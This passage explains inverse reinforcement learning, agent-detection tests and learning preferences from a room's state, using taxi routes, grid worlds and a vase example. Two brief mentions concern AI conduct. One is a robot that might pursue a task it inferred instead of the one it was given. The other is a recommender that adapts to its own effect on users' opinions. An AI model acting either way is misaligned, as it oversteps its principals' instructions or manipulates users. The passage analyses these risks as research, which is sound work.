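Amin and Singh also ran a more realistic simulation, in which the experimenter could only add or remove walls in a 10 by 10 maze. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the others were worth nothing. They first applied Ng and Russell's method to single mazes, trying 100 of them with a range of penalties. Even the best combination got the reward of at least one square wrong by more than 5. This is a poor result, since the reward was zero in 94 squares, which should have suited the method's penalty. Choosing new mazes based on earlier results worked much better.

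Ambiguity about the reward doesn't matter if someone only wants a robot to copy an expert in the same surroundings, because any reward function with the same best policy will do, as Skalse and colleagues stress. It becomes a problem when the surroundings change. Suppose a driver regularly takes a turning that leads to a clear road on three mornings out of four and a traffic jam on the other. From the driver's choices, an observer can learn at most that the turning is worth 5 on average. A clear road might be worth 10 and a jam −10, both might be worth 5, or a clear road might be worth nothing and a jam 20. If roadworks then make the jam certain, the turning is worth −10, 5 or 20, depending on which of these is true. Skalse and colleagues prove that, when a reward may depend on the outcome of an action like this, learning in one environment can leave the reward completely undetermined wherever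 the new dynamics differ. Most people would dismiss the possibility that the driver values jams, but they would be relying on what they know about drivers in general, not on this driver's behaviour.

### From feature counts to probabilities

Nobody can rewire a city to study its drivers. Researchers who study routes have mostly reduced the number of unknowns instead. In 2004, Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. For a road route, these might be miles of motorway and the number of left turns. The reward for a whole route is then

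$$\text{reward} = \theta_1 f_1 + \theta_2 f_2 + \dots$$

where each *f* counts a feature along the route and each θ is its unknown weight.

If a model's routes have the same average feature counts as the drivers' routes, they also earn the same average reward, whatever the weights are. One can therefore match the drivers' performance without knowing what they want. But many patterns of driving have the same averages. For example, three routes to a station might differ only in having zero, one or two sharp left turns, and drivers might average 0.24 sharp lefts per trip. Perhaps 24% of them take the route with one turn and the rest take the route with none, or perhaps 12% take the route with two and the rest take the route with none.

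Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, settle this by choosing the pattern with the greatest *entropy*, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread:

$$\text{maximise } -\sum_{\text{routes}} P \ln P \quad \text{so that} \quad \sum_{\text{routes}} P f = \text{the drivers' average counts}$$

The idea is to match the counts without adding any preference that the counts don't require. To solve it, one gives each constraint a multiplier, θ for the feature counts and μ for the requirement that probabilities add up to one. Setting the derivative for each route to zero gives

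$$-\ln P - 1 + \theta \cdot f + \mu = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad P(\text{route}) = \frac{e^{\theta \cdot f}}{\text{sum of the same term over all routes}}$$

This is noisy rationality again, applied to whole routes. The multipliers are the reward weights. In the solution to the station example, about 80% of drivers take the route with no sharp lefts, 17% take the route with one and 4% take the route with two. Each extra sharp left divides a route's probability by a little less than five.

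To fit the weights, the algorithm compares each feature's count in the drivers' actual routes with the count the model predicts. It raises the weight if the actual count is higher and lowers it if the actual count is lower. For example, if drivers use more motorway than the model predicts, the weight on motorway goes up. When each action has only one possible outcome, this process can't get stuck at weights that are better than their neighbours but not the best overall. A city has too many routes to list, so the algorithm works backwards from the destination, adding up the routes from each junction, and then forwards from the start to calculate how often drivers would use each road under the model.

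Models that apply noisy rationality at each junction can predict different amounts of traffic on equally good routes. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first road. Such a model assigns half the traffic to the route that branches off alone and a quarter to each of the others, and the shares may differ on the way back. The maximum entropy model applies noisy rationality to whole routes, so it assigns each a third. But it can also skew the traffic. If a route splits for one block around a small park, the model counts it as two routes and assigns it almost twice the traffic.

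The 2008 version is only approximate when actions have random outcomes, and it makes agents seem more willing to take risks than they are. Ziebart and others corrected this in 2010 with *maximum causal entropy*, which counts only the randomness in the agent's own choices. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes it as the most popular form of IRL.

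### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on over 100,000 miles of driving, recorded from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers over 12 weeks. The road map had more than 300,000 segments and 900,000 possible moves between them. They described each route with 22 counts, such as miles of road with a given speed or number of lanes, and turns of each kind. After splitting the recordings into about 13,000 trips, they discarded roughly 30%. They learned the weights from a fifth of the rest, then predicted the routes of the other 7,403 trips from their starting points and destinations.

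| Model | Average share of the route's distance predicted correctly | Trips predicted correctly for at least 90% of their distance |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Largest margin | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Noisy choice at each junction | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Cheapest route, using the junction model's costs | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Rawat and Rust say the model predicted nearly 80% of paths correctly, but 78.8% is the average share of a trip's distance that it predicted correctly. It got about half the trips right or nearly right. It did slightly better than all the models it was compared with, but most of its accuracy can be matched by assuming that taxis take the fastest route. Anyone who knows the map and the destination can therefore predict a taxi's route fairly well without knowing anything about the driver.

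The weights give more detail about what drivers want. Because their scale is arbitrary, Ziebart and colleagues converted them to seconds by assuming a speed of 65 miles per hour on interstates. Each road segment then carried a fixed penalty of 1.4 seconds in addition to its other penalties, so the drivers seemed to avoid routes made up of many short segments. A fixed penalty would not change the behaviour of the parrot, which goes on pressing buttons indefinitely. It does affect the choice of taxi route, because a trip ends and different routes have different numbers of segments.

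Ziebart and colleagues discarded trips that were too short, too noisy or "too cyclic". A taxi circling a station in search of a passenger would probably have counted as too cyclic. Its driver has a clear purpose, but a model of travel from one place to another can't represent it.

*Navigate Like a Cabbie*, a companion paper by Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), also used the method to infer a driver's destination from the first part of a route. This is inverse planning, except that the researchers learned the drivers' costs from data, whereas Baker and colleagues assumed that every step costs the same.

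### Google Maps and later work

As far as Rawat and Rust know, the largest published use of IRL is in Google Maps. They report that Barnes and colleagues (2024) fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. The function covers trade-offs between traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16% to 24% worldwide.

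This is strong evidence that the method is useful, but weaker evidence about what drivers want, because different reward functions can recommend the same routes. The result is also hard to interpret. A person could read all 22 weights in the Pittsburgh model and see that a kind of turn was penalised, but nobody can inspect 360 million parameters like that. Liang and colleagues (2025) have tried to make such models easier to interpret by training a small, conventional choice model to imitate a large one, then reading the preferences off the small model. This summarises the large model, which may or may not have captured the travellers' real reasons.

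Others have tried to separate the reward from shaping. In adversarial IRL, which Fu and colleagues introduced in 2018, one network learns to tell an expert's behaviour from a learner's imitation, and the learner improves until the difference is hard to detect. The first network has two parts, one for the reward and one for the shaping term, and the researchers keep only the reward. Rawat and Rust describe a test in which researchers disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot. The reward from adversarial IRL let the robot learn a new way of crawling, while a robot trained by a similar method without this separation failed completely. But the proof that the method finds the true reward holds only if the same action in the same state always has the same outcome, and if the reward depends on the state alone. The parrot that likes pressing the left button would break the second condition,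 because its reward depends on its action.

In 2023, Zhao and Liang applied adversarial IRL to taxis in Shanghai. Rawat and Rust think the method succeeded because a turn reliably leads to the expected road, and because the aim was to match observed routes, not to predict what drivers would do if something changed.

### Why roads are a favourable case

One advantage of studying roads is that the outcome of each move is certain. Another is that the observer has the map, and so knows every state and every available move, including nearly all the shortcuts a driver could have taken.

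The kind of goal is known as well. Everyone assumes that drivers have a destination and want to reach it while keeping some mixture of time, effort, fuel and stress low. The researchers also chose the features that might matter. They only had to discover how drivers weigh those features against each other, such as how many extra seconds of driving a person would accept to avoid a sharp left. That is a much smaller question than what a car is for, and a good answer still depends on the list of features. Pittsburgh is hilly, but steepness wasn't among the 22 features. If drivers there avoid steep streets, and those streets are mostly small, the fitted model will penalise small streets instead.

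Trips to different destinations also help, much as Amin and Singh's mazes do. Ziebart and colleagues assume that the drivers' weights stay the same wherever they are going, so each new destination a passenger chooses shows the same preferences in a slightly different environment, even though the researchers could not change the city itself.

### Economists and the same formula

Economists had been working on the same problem since the 1980s under the name *dynamic discrete choice*. They wanted to know people's preferences to predict the effects of untried policies. For example, Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, and the tax has varied little over the years, so past data could not directly show what a lower tax would do. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated what Danes want from their cars, then used the estimates to simulate other taxes.

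Rawat and Rust show that the two fields arrived at almost the same mathematics. In the economists' version, people always choose the best option, but each option's reward includes an extra part that only they can see. If this part follows the bell-like Gumbel distribution, people's choices look noisily rational to an outside observer, even though they make no mistakes.

A taxi driver who takes a slow road may have made an error, or may have had a good reason that the data don't include, such as needing petrol. Both explanations lead to the same formula and the same estimated weights, so watching more trips of the same kind won't tell them apart. The difference matters for a navigation app, because suggesting the fast road helps a driver who made an error but only annoys one who needed petrol.

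Economists also face the ambiguity that Cao and colleagues describe, and they usually deal with it by picking an *anchor action* in each state and assuming its reward is known. In the parrot example, two actions in each of two states give four unknown rewards, but the behaviour gives only two independent numbers, the share of left presses in the light and in the dark. Fixing the reward for the right button in both states leaves two unknown rewards, which can be calculated from those two numbers.

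But the answer depends on the anchor being right. If an economist assumes that pressing the right button is always worth 0, the calculation gives 2 for pressing the left one, and the economist concludes that the parrot likes the button. This conclusion fits the original behaviour perfectly. If the parrot really likes light, though, pressing the right button during a lit minute is worth 4, not 0, because the bird is enjoying the light at the time. The economist will then predict that faulty wiring makes no difference, but the share of left presses will fall from 88% to 73%.

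Sometimes a good anchor is available. Lee and colleagues (2026) studied people who read fiction in instalments, and assumed that leaving the story brings no reward, either then or later. This let them separate readers' enjoyment of the current chapter from their hope of a better one later. The assumption seems reasonable for most chapters, though leaving after a cliffhanger may have a negative reward.

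Some evidence suggests that such assumptions can be good enough. Rawat and Rust cite Todd and Wolpin (2006), who estimated preferences from people outside a field experiment's treatment group and accurately predicted how the treated group would behave. Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021) found that some predictions about new situations are the same under every reward function that fits the data, so an observer can make them without knowing which function is right.

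Neither field has done much work on people who make systematic mistakes. Rawat and Rust remark that if a chess program can beat every human, humans evidently don't play chess optimally, and a method that assumes they do will infer the wrong goals. It might conclude, for example, that a player who leaves a queen undefended every few games wants to lose it, when the player probably doesn't.

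## Deciding whether a moving object is an agent or a device

Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the observed object has a goal. Applied to a falling stone, it would infer a reward for being near the ground. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) instead ask whether an object is better described as an agent, which acts to bring something about, or as a device, which only responds to its inputs. They treat this as a choice between Dennett's intentional and physical stances, and use Bayes' rule to make it.

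Newton's laws directly predict the parabola that a thrown stone follows, whereas saying that the stone wants to reach the ground would still leave its path to be explained. A thermostat is a borderline case because it can be described about equally simply as a device ("if the room is colder than the setting, turn on the heating") or as an agent ("keep the room close to the setting").

Their other example is the policy network in AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. The network picks a move directly from the board position and plays well even without looking ahead. It is as reactive as the thermostat, but describing it as a device requires a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a good deal of its behavior. So a thing can count as an agent here without planning. The answer also depends on the observer,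 since someone with all those numbers and a fast computer would have less need to describe the network by its goal.

### A triangle and four balloons

To test this, Orseau and colleagues built a simulated grid with walls and four balloons (red, green, blue and magenta). A triangle moves through the grid one square at a time, and the observer can see the whole grid.

If the triangle is a device, its move depends only on what is in the square ahead (a wall, nothing, or one of the four balloons) and the direction of its last move. That makes 24 possible situations. A set of rules assigns one of four moves to each, so there are 4<sup>24</sup>, or about 280 trillion, possible sets. If the triangle is an agent, it is heading for one of the four balloons by the shortest route. Either way, it may sometimes depart from its rules or route, and the observer doesn't know how often.

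The observer doesn't have to settle on one rule book or one balloon. A *mixture* averages the probability of the observed path over all the hypotheses of one kind, including all the possible error rates. The two mixtures start with equal priors of 1/2, which cancel:

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{path}) = \frac{M_{\text{agent}}}{M_{\text{agent}} + M_{\text{device}}}$$

Suppose the triangle takes ten steps upwards through empty squares, so that it is in the same situation every time. Each step is the only best move for reaching the magenta balloon, and wrong for the other three. If the triangle is heading for magenta and errs at a rate ε, the probability of the path is (1 − ε)<sup>10</sup>. Averaging over every error rate from 0 to 1 gives

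$$\int_0^1 (1-\varepsilon)^{10}\, d\varepsilon = \frac{1}{11}$$

Magenta has a weight of 1/4. The other balloons add almost nothing, because a triangle heading for one of them would have had to make ten mistakes in a row. The agent mixture therefore gives the path a probability of 1/4 × 1/11, or 0.0227.

For the device mixture, the observer starts with no idea which way the triangle goes in this situation, so the first step up has a probability of 1/4. Having seen one step up, the observer gives the next a probability of 2/5, then 3/6, and so on:

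$$\frac{1}{4} \times \frac{2}{5} \times \frac{3}{6} \times \dots \times \frac{10}{13} = \frac{3! \times 10!}{13!} \approx 0.0035$$

The probability that the triangle is an agent is then 0.0227 / (0.0227 + 0.0035), or about 0.87.

This result depends heavily on how many goals the observer considers. If all the possible destinations are equally likely and only one fits the path, the same ten moves by the triangle would give a probability of an agent of 0.96 with one destination, 0.5 with 26, and 0.21 with 100. At 26 destinations, the two mixtures are exactly equal.

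A puck sliding across ice towards the magenta balloon would also get 0.87, or 0.95 if it slid for twenty squares. The device mixture gives "keep going straight" no more weight than any other habit. Anyone who knew about momentum would give it much more weight and call the puck a device.

### Circles, walls and detours

Orseau and colleagues steered the triangle along various paths and calculated how well each mixture explained them. The scores in the table are negative logarithms of the path's probability, so lower is better. Each point of difference multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

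| Path | Device score | Agent score | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| A roundabout route to the blue balloon | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Turning whenever there is a wall ahead | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Starting for one balloon, then going to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

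The rule about turning at walls is enough to predict the triangle's path, without a goal of avoiding them. The paper gives another figure for this path that doesn't agree with these two, though it also favours a device by a wide margin. The roundabout route took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough. It still counts as an agent's path, because the blue balloon is hard to reach and something that reacted only to the square ahead would probably never have got there.

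To explain the change of destination, Orseau and colleagues had to let agents switch goals, as Baker and colleagues had done for the aliens in the maze. They set the probability of a switch at step *t* to 1/(*t* + 1), so switches become rarer over time. If agents cannot switch goals, the agent score for that path is 92.1 and the triangle counts as a device. The result therefore depends on whether the observer assumes that agents can switch goals.

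For the random path, the test gives a probability of 0.92 that the triangle is a device. But a hypothesis that gave each direction a probability of 1/4 would have scored 138.6, making it about 20 times as probable as the device mixture. Moving at random is arguably one way of being a device, so calling the triangle a device isn't wrong. The 0.92 is still misleading, because neither the agent description nor the device description helps to predict the triangle's movement, and the test cannot show this.

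For things more complicated than triangles, Orseau and colleagues suggest giving every possible program a prior that halves with each extra bit in its description. But an observer can redescribe any device as an agent whose goal is to do exactly what the device does. If the observer lowers a device's prior for the computing time it needs but doesn't lower an agent's prior for the time it spends planning, everything may look like an agent. To fix this, Orseau and colleagues suggest counting each bit in the description of a goal twice. That might work, but the evidence doesn't show that two is the right number.

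### The blue-minimizing robot

*The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (Scott Alexander, 2011) describes a machine that rolls forward, scans the scene with a camera, and fires a laser at any area where the blue in the image passes a certain level. Someone watching would conclude that its goal is obviously to eliminate blue objects. Perhaps a hospital built it to destroy cancer cells stained with blue dye, or a government built it to fight terrorists in blue uniforms.

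Then somebody puts the robot in a room with a grey projector that casts a hologram of a blue object. Every time the robot comes in, it ignores the projector and shoots at the hologram, to no effect. If somebody fits the robot with a lens that inverts colours, it does nothing to stop them, and afterwards it shoots at yellow things.

One could try to keep attributing the goal to the robot by adding exceptions for holograms and defining "blue" as whatever the camera registers as blue. Alexander compares this to overfitting a curve. He says the robot is "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer", and that the goal of destroying blue things belonged to whoever had it built.

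This may go a little too far. A thermostat in a drawer is only a switch that responds to temperature, but on the wall it keeps a room at 20 degrees through cold nights and open windows. Similarly, the robot keeps its surroundings clear of blue as long as they contain no holograms or lenses. "It gets rid of blue things" predicts the robot's behavior well on an ordinary day, which is all Dennett requires for attributing a goal, but it would be a mistake to rely on that prediction in the room with the projector.

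Someone who sees the robot only on ordinary days can't tell whether it just fires at blue or wants there to be less blue. Both hypotheses assign the same probability to each shot, so the method of Orseau and colleagues would leave the prior odds unchanged. Seeing the robot shoot at the hologram doesn't settle the question either, because an agent that wanted less blue but had never heard of holograms would do the same. Alexander deals with this by supposing that the robot also has a human-level intelligence in a side module, and that somebody teaches it exactly how the projector works. The robot still shoots at the hologram, because nothing in its program connects that knowledge to the laser.

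### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this kind of tampering to define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A company that sets its prices to make a profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. But a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe wouldn't change if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

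Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, but there is ice, and it ends up on the side it chose only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$$

and if it goes left, the chance is 0.30. Now the experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse ends up on the side it chose only 25% of the time. The two chances swap, and a mouse that wants cheese should start going left. A clockwork mouse that always goes right would carry on as before.

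The real mouse has to know about the change, though. If the experimenter alters the ice for a single trial, the mouse can't find out in time, and we learn nothing from its choice. Kenton and colleagues therefore make the change on every trial, let the mouse learn, and record what it does once its behaviour has settled.

To find out what the mouse wants, the experimenter also has to break some of the links between its choice, where it ends up, and whether it gets cheese. Suppose the mouse now gets cheese equally often wherever it ends up. If it stops responding to changes in the ice, it only cared where it ended up because of the cheese. If it still changes its choices to reach the right-hand square, being in that square is a goal in itself. The experimenter can also make the mouse's choice have no effect. If the mouse still turns towards the cheese, it isn't doing so for the sake of the result,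 and perhaps the smell just draws it that way.

These experiments resemble rewiring the parrot's lamp, except that the observer doesn't assume the parrot wants anything. They can also miss a real preference. The parrot that likes the left button presses it 88% of the time whatever the wiring, so an experimenter who could change only the wiring would classify the parrot as a device.

#### Two objections to judging by behaviour alone

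Kenton and colleagues criticise the earlier test on two grounds. First, if a system has very few possible behaviours, the observer has nothing to compress, because a single choice between left and right is already as short as a description can be. The triangle has a similar problem. After one step that suits only magenta, both mixtures give a probability of exactly 1/4, so the observer has learned nothing about whether the triangle is an agent. Second, the test considers only what a system actually does, so it may mistake something that is optimal by accident, like the rock in the pipe, for an agent. It could make the same mistake with the sliding puck, which moving the balloon would immediately reveal.

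The two approaches also disagree about AlphaGo's policy network. If the rules changed so that the player with less territory won, the trained network would keep making the same moves and lose. Kenton and colleagues say that such a trained policy generally isn't an agent, because it no longer changes. They count the training process as an agent, because training under the new rules would have produced a different network. Likewise, if the heater started to cool the room, an existing thermostat would keep switching it on in the cold, but the designers would have built a different thermostat had they known. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat as an agent only when it is considered together with the process that created it.

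This fits Alexander's view that the robot's goal belonged to the people who had it built. But it also relies on history, as Millikan's definition of function does, and that history is hard to use for an observer who finds a thermostat and knows nothing about its designers. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) proposes a definition that doesn't depend on history. (A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent can't see the whole state of the world.) Under this definition, the observer starts from the machine alone and looks for a consistent way to interpret its internal states as beliefs about a hidden world. But even a machine with no outputs can then be interpreted as influencing that world, although such "actions" exist only in the interpretation.

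Anyone predicting what the finished network will do under new rules needs to know that the network itself fails to adapt. Its training matters for explaining why it is so good under the old rules. The question "is it an agent?" can therefore be answered either way unless the person asking says whether they want to predict the network's behavior or explain its skill.

#### What the experimenter has to be able to do

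Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies the agents in a system and their goals, but only under demanding assumptions. The experimenter must be able to make each variable depend on its causes in any way, and the agents must understand every change and respond to it in the best possible way. The mouse example has three variables (the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese) and a rule that governs each. To find out which of these six affect which others, the experimenter must test 30 ordered pairs, each with the other four held fixed in various combinations. This is feasible in a computer simulation but would be very difficult with people such as taxi drivers.

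The results also depend on which variables the experimenter includes. If cheese isn't among them, the procedure will identify being in the right-hand square as the mouse's goal. The number of agents it finds can also change. In one common design for a learning program, a part called the critic predicts rewards and another part, the actor, acts on those predictions. The procedure finds two agents with different goals when every variable is included, but one agent that seeks reward when there are fewer variables. Kenton and colleagues accept both descriptions. But if a person and a robot share exactly the same goal, the procedure wrongly counts them as a single agent.

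Within these limits, the test can reveal an aim that designers thought they had left out. Kenton and colleagues consider a system that recommends articles and is rewarded for the number of clicks predicted by a model of each user's original opinions. Tom Everitt, one of Kenton's co-authors, had proposed this design with others in 2021 to avoid giving the system an incentive to change people's minds. But developers would probably fit the model to records of what people clicked on after seeing recommendations. If people's opinions began to shift differently, the model would change, and so would the recommendations. The system would then be adapting to its own effect on opinions, which by this test is a sign that it is trying to influence them.

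### Finding where an agent begins and ends

Anyone who uses these tests already knows which thing to test. For example, the triangle is a single yellow shape, and the experimenter has a variable called "the mouse's choice". But in a raw recording of thousands of changing numbers, nobody has marked which numbers belong together.

One way to find objects in such a recording is to look for boundaries. A *Markov blanket* is a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside, so that once the observer knows the blanket, the inside provides no further information about the outside. For example, someone who recorded everything that passed through the walls, door and windows of a house could predict its effect on the street without knowing what went on indoors. Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, wrote a program that searches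 for the boundaries of this kind, fixed or moving, that make the whole system simplest to describe. In a simulated fuse, it identified the flame as an object, even though the flame's material keeps changing.

The program doesn't always find the same objects. On Newton's cradle, the desk toy in which a row of hanging balls passes a knock from one end to the other, it most often treated whichever balls were moving as one object that keeps changing sides. Second most often, it treated the balls swinging on one side as the object, those on the other side as its environment, and the still balls between them as the boundary. People also see the toy in both ways. These objects are not yet agents, and Possati (2026) points out in *Design, Cups, and Blankets* that finding a boundary doesn't reveal what the thing inside it ought to do.

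Gunnar Zarncke's 2025 project, *unsupervised agent discovery*, tries to find agents by first finding their boundaries. His program discards variables that rarely change, then groups the rest by how much information they share. It checks whether each group has a Markov blanket, allowing for a small leak because an agent with a perfect boundary could neither learn nor communicate. If the check fails, the program repeats the grouping with fewer groups. Finally, it sorts the variables in each group into inputs, outputs and internal states. Zarncke proposes using inverse reinforcement learning to infer each agent's goals from these variables, but the program doesn't do this yet.

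Zarncke tested the program on simulated data from simple controllers sharing an environment. When the controllers interacted or shared resources, the program soon merged them into one agent. It also counted several solar panels as one agent because they all responded identically to the sun. Zarncke came to think that this made sense, and perhaps it does if the aim is only to predict what the panels do. But it would give the wrong answer to someone who wanted to know how many things to switch off. It is also doubtful whether a solar panel should count as an agent, since the inputs, outputs and boundary it has are also found in the blue-minimizing robot.

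Zarncke says that the method can't yet find agents in real-world data. The computation required grows very quickly with the number of variables, and an unrecorded common cause could lead the method to draw boundaries in the wrong places. He notes that intervening would help, as it does for Kenton and colleagues, and that people who wonder whether something is an agent prod it to see if it gets out of the way. The Foresight Institute page *Gunnar Zarncke* lists the project among its work for 2026. The project aims to give regulators a way to detect agents without relying on what the designers say.

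### Using one agent to recognise another

Another approach is to search for things that act as though they were choosing. *Learning to See Agents with Deep Variational Inference* (Muppidi, 2025) trained a neural network on the raw pixels of three simple video games. The network models changes on the screen as the effects of hidden actions taken by some of the things on it. When an obstacle disappeared, the network predicted that a figure would take the direct path to its goal, as the infants expected of the jumping circle.

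*Artificial Empathy* (Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan, 2026) starts from the idea that people understand others by imagining themselves in the other person's place. The paper's program uses its own trained agent as a template and searches its surroundings for anything whose behaviour a modified version of that agent could have produced.

They tested it on a 15-by-15 grid. One agent learned to collect three pieces of food, and another learned to reach the lower-left edge. Each step slightly reduced an agent's reward, so shorter routes scored higher. The program then started with a copy of the food-collecting agent and observed the other agent alongside a decoy that moved at random. It had no information about which of the two was the agent, what actions either had taken, or what rewards they had received. It adjusted its copy to predict the next state of the grid, with penalties for differing too much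 from the original and for spreading its predictions across several possible actions.

To see what the program had learned, Kuhn and colleagues had it play the edge game itself. After 35 episodes, its average performance over five runs was far better than a random walk's and close to that of the agent it had watched. They conclude that it had implicitly distinguished the agent from the decoy, because copying the decoy would not have led it to any particular place.

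The result is encouraging, but Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that the test was small. It included only one real agent, the program had access to the whole grid, and they had chosen a template that closely resembled its target in structure. They haven't tested what happens when the template and target are less alike, or how much the result depends on the weights they gave to the various penalties. A random walker is also about the easiest decoy to reject, because nothing predicts its next step very well. The program might well learn to imitate a harder decoy, one that is as predictable as the agent but has no goal, such as a ball that rolls steadily towards the opposite corner.

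## Reading preferences from a room with an unbroken vase

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) argues that an observer who arrives after everyone has left can still learn what people want from the state of the place, because people arrange their surroundings to suit themselves. Someone who gives a robot an instruction usually forgets to list everything it shouldn't do along the way, and the robot may be able to infer some of what is missing from the state of the room.

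In the main example in *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019), Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door, and the shortest path runs through a vase. The instruction doesn't mention the vase, so the robot would knock it over. But Alice has been walking around the room for some time and the vase is still intact. If she had wanted it broken, she would have broken it, and if she hadn't cared, she would probably have broken it by now.

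An intact vase is strong evidence that Alice is careful only if an indifferent person would probably have broken it. Suppose that Alice is equally likely to be careful or indifferent, that a careful person never breaks the vase, and that an indifferent person has a 10% chance of breaking it on each pass. If Alice is indifferent, the vase survives 10 passes with probability 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.35, and 50 passes with probability 0.005. Finding it intact therefore raises the probability that she is careful from 0.5 to 0.74 after 10 passes and to 0.995 after 50. If the vase stands in a corner where an indifferent person has only a 0.1% chance of breaking it on each pass, finding it intact after 50 passes raises the probability only to 0.51.

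Dust, by contrast, settles on the vase without any effort from Alice, so the robot shouldn't conclude that she wants it there. But AIhub's *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (2021) points out that a house of cards "certainly didn't build itself", so whoever put in the effort must have cared about it.

### Adding up the possible histories

Shah and colleagues turned this reasoning into an algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP). It assumes that Alice's reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as the number of broken vases, and that she has pursued it with noisy rationality for a known number of steps. For any candidate set of weights, the probability of the present state is

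$$P(\text{state} \mid \text{reward}) = \sum_{\text{histories ending in that state}} P(\text{history} \mid \text{reward})$$

A history is one complete sequence of situations and actions. Its probability combines how likely Alice was to start in the first situation, how likely she was to make each choice, and how likely each choice was to have the outcome it did. If the candidate reward ignores vases, much of the probability goes to histories that end with a broken vase. Those histories don't match the room, so they aren't included in the sum, and the total is low.

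The algorithm then changes the weights to make the present state more probable. If Alice's actual history were available, the algorithm could use maximum causal entropy IRL, which compares the features along her path with those that the current weights predict. Because it isn't, the algorithm calculates the adjustment for every possible history and averages the results, counting each history in proportion to its probability given the present state and the current weights. It then repeats the process with the new weights. Histories share many steps, so the algorithm can compute the average one time step at a time instead of listing every history.

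In the 10% example, let *w* be Alice's dislike of breaking the vase, on a scale where each extra unit divides the odds of a breakage on any pass by about 2.7. When *w* is zero, the model predicts five collisions in 50 passes, but the histories that fit the room contain none, so the algorithm raises *w*. When *w* is 1, the model still predicts about two collisions, so the algorithm raises it again. This would continue forever, because a stronger dislike always makes an intact vase a little more probable.

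Shah and colleagues use a bell curve as the prior, which favours small weights and so stops the process. With a standard deviation of 1, *w* settles at about 0.6 after 10 passes and 1.4 after 50. With a standard deviation of 3, it settles at about 2.9 after 50 passes. The vase is good evidence that Alice cares, but the estimate of how much she cares depends heavily on the prior.

### Trains, apples and a distant vase

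Shah and colleagues ran six tests in small grid worlds. Their robot's final reward combined the reward it had inferred with the one in its instructions. They compared this robot with three others. The first only followed its instructions. The second also lost points for changing any feature of the room from its initial state. The third used *relative reachability*, which penalises a robot for making situations harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing.

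| Test | Instructions only | Penalty for changes | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the way | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Batteries, easy | Succeeds | Only with a small penalty | Only with a small penalty | Succeeds |
| Batteries, hard | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
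| Distant vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The toy train runs round a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. The robot penalized for changes breaks the train immediately, because a broken train stays where it is. RLSP gives no weight to the train's position, since the train would move whatever Alice wanted, but it infers that she wants the train intact.

In the apple test, the robot's specified reward is zero everywhere, so it has no task. It finds two apples in a basket near some trees and knows that the basket was empty when Alice started. Alice must have put them there, so the robot infers a positive reward for apples in the basket and starts picking more, which the other robots have no reason to do. It also wrongly infers that Alice dislikes leaving apples on the trees and slightly enjoys carrying them, though the true reward includes neither preference.

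This is an impressive inference from a single state, but the choice of features made it easier. The reward is proportional to the number of apples in the basket, so the robot can't consider that Alice might have needed two apples for a pie and now has enough. Shah and colleagues also doubt that such inferences are always welcome, since a robot might carry out a task it has inferred instead of the one Alice gave it.

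In the battery tests, the train stops if it goes ten steps without a new battery, and one of the two original batteries is already gone. The easy instructions include keeping the train running, while the hard ones include only the purple door. RLSP infers from the missing battery that Alice wants the train to run, and fetches the other battery when the train needs it. It also infers that she dislikes batteries. In this small world, Alice would behave almost the same way whether she wanted a running train or fewer batteries, so the evidence barely distinguishes the two.

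In the last test, as with the vase in the corner, Alice's route never took her near the vase, but the robot's route goes straight through it. RLSP infers almost no penalty for breaking the vase, so the robot breaks it. When Shah and colleagues withheld Alice's starting point and made every starting state equally likely, the robot avoided the vase, because she might have started at the purple door and had to walk around the vase. They remark that uncertainty can therefore improve the results, but this improvement looks like luck, because the robot was relying on risks to the vase that Alice's real journey never created.

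*Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) later used the same room but described it differently, as a test in which an algorithm *should* learn little about vases. That seems right as a judgement of the inference, but a robot still needs some other reason to be careful with things that nobody has had a chance to break.

### What the robot has to know already

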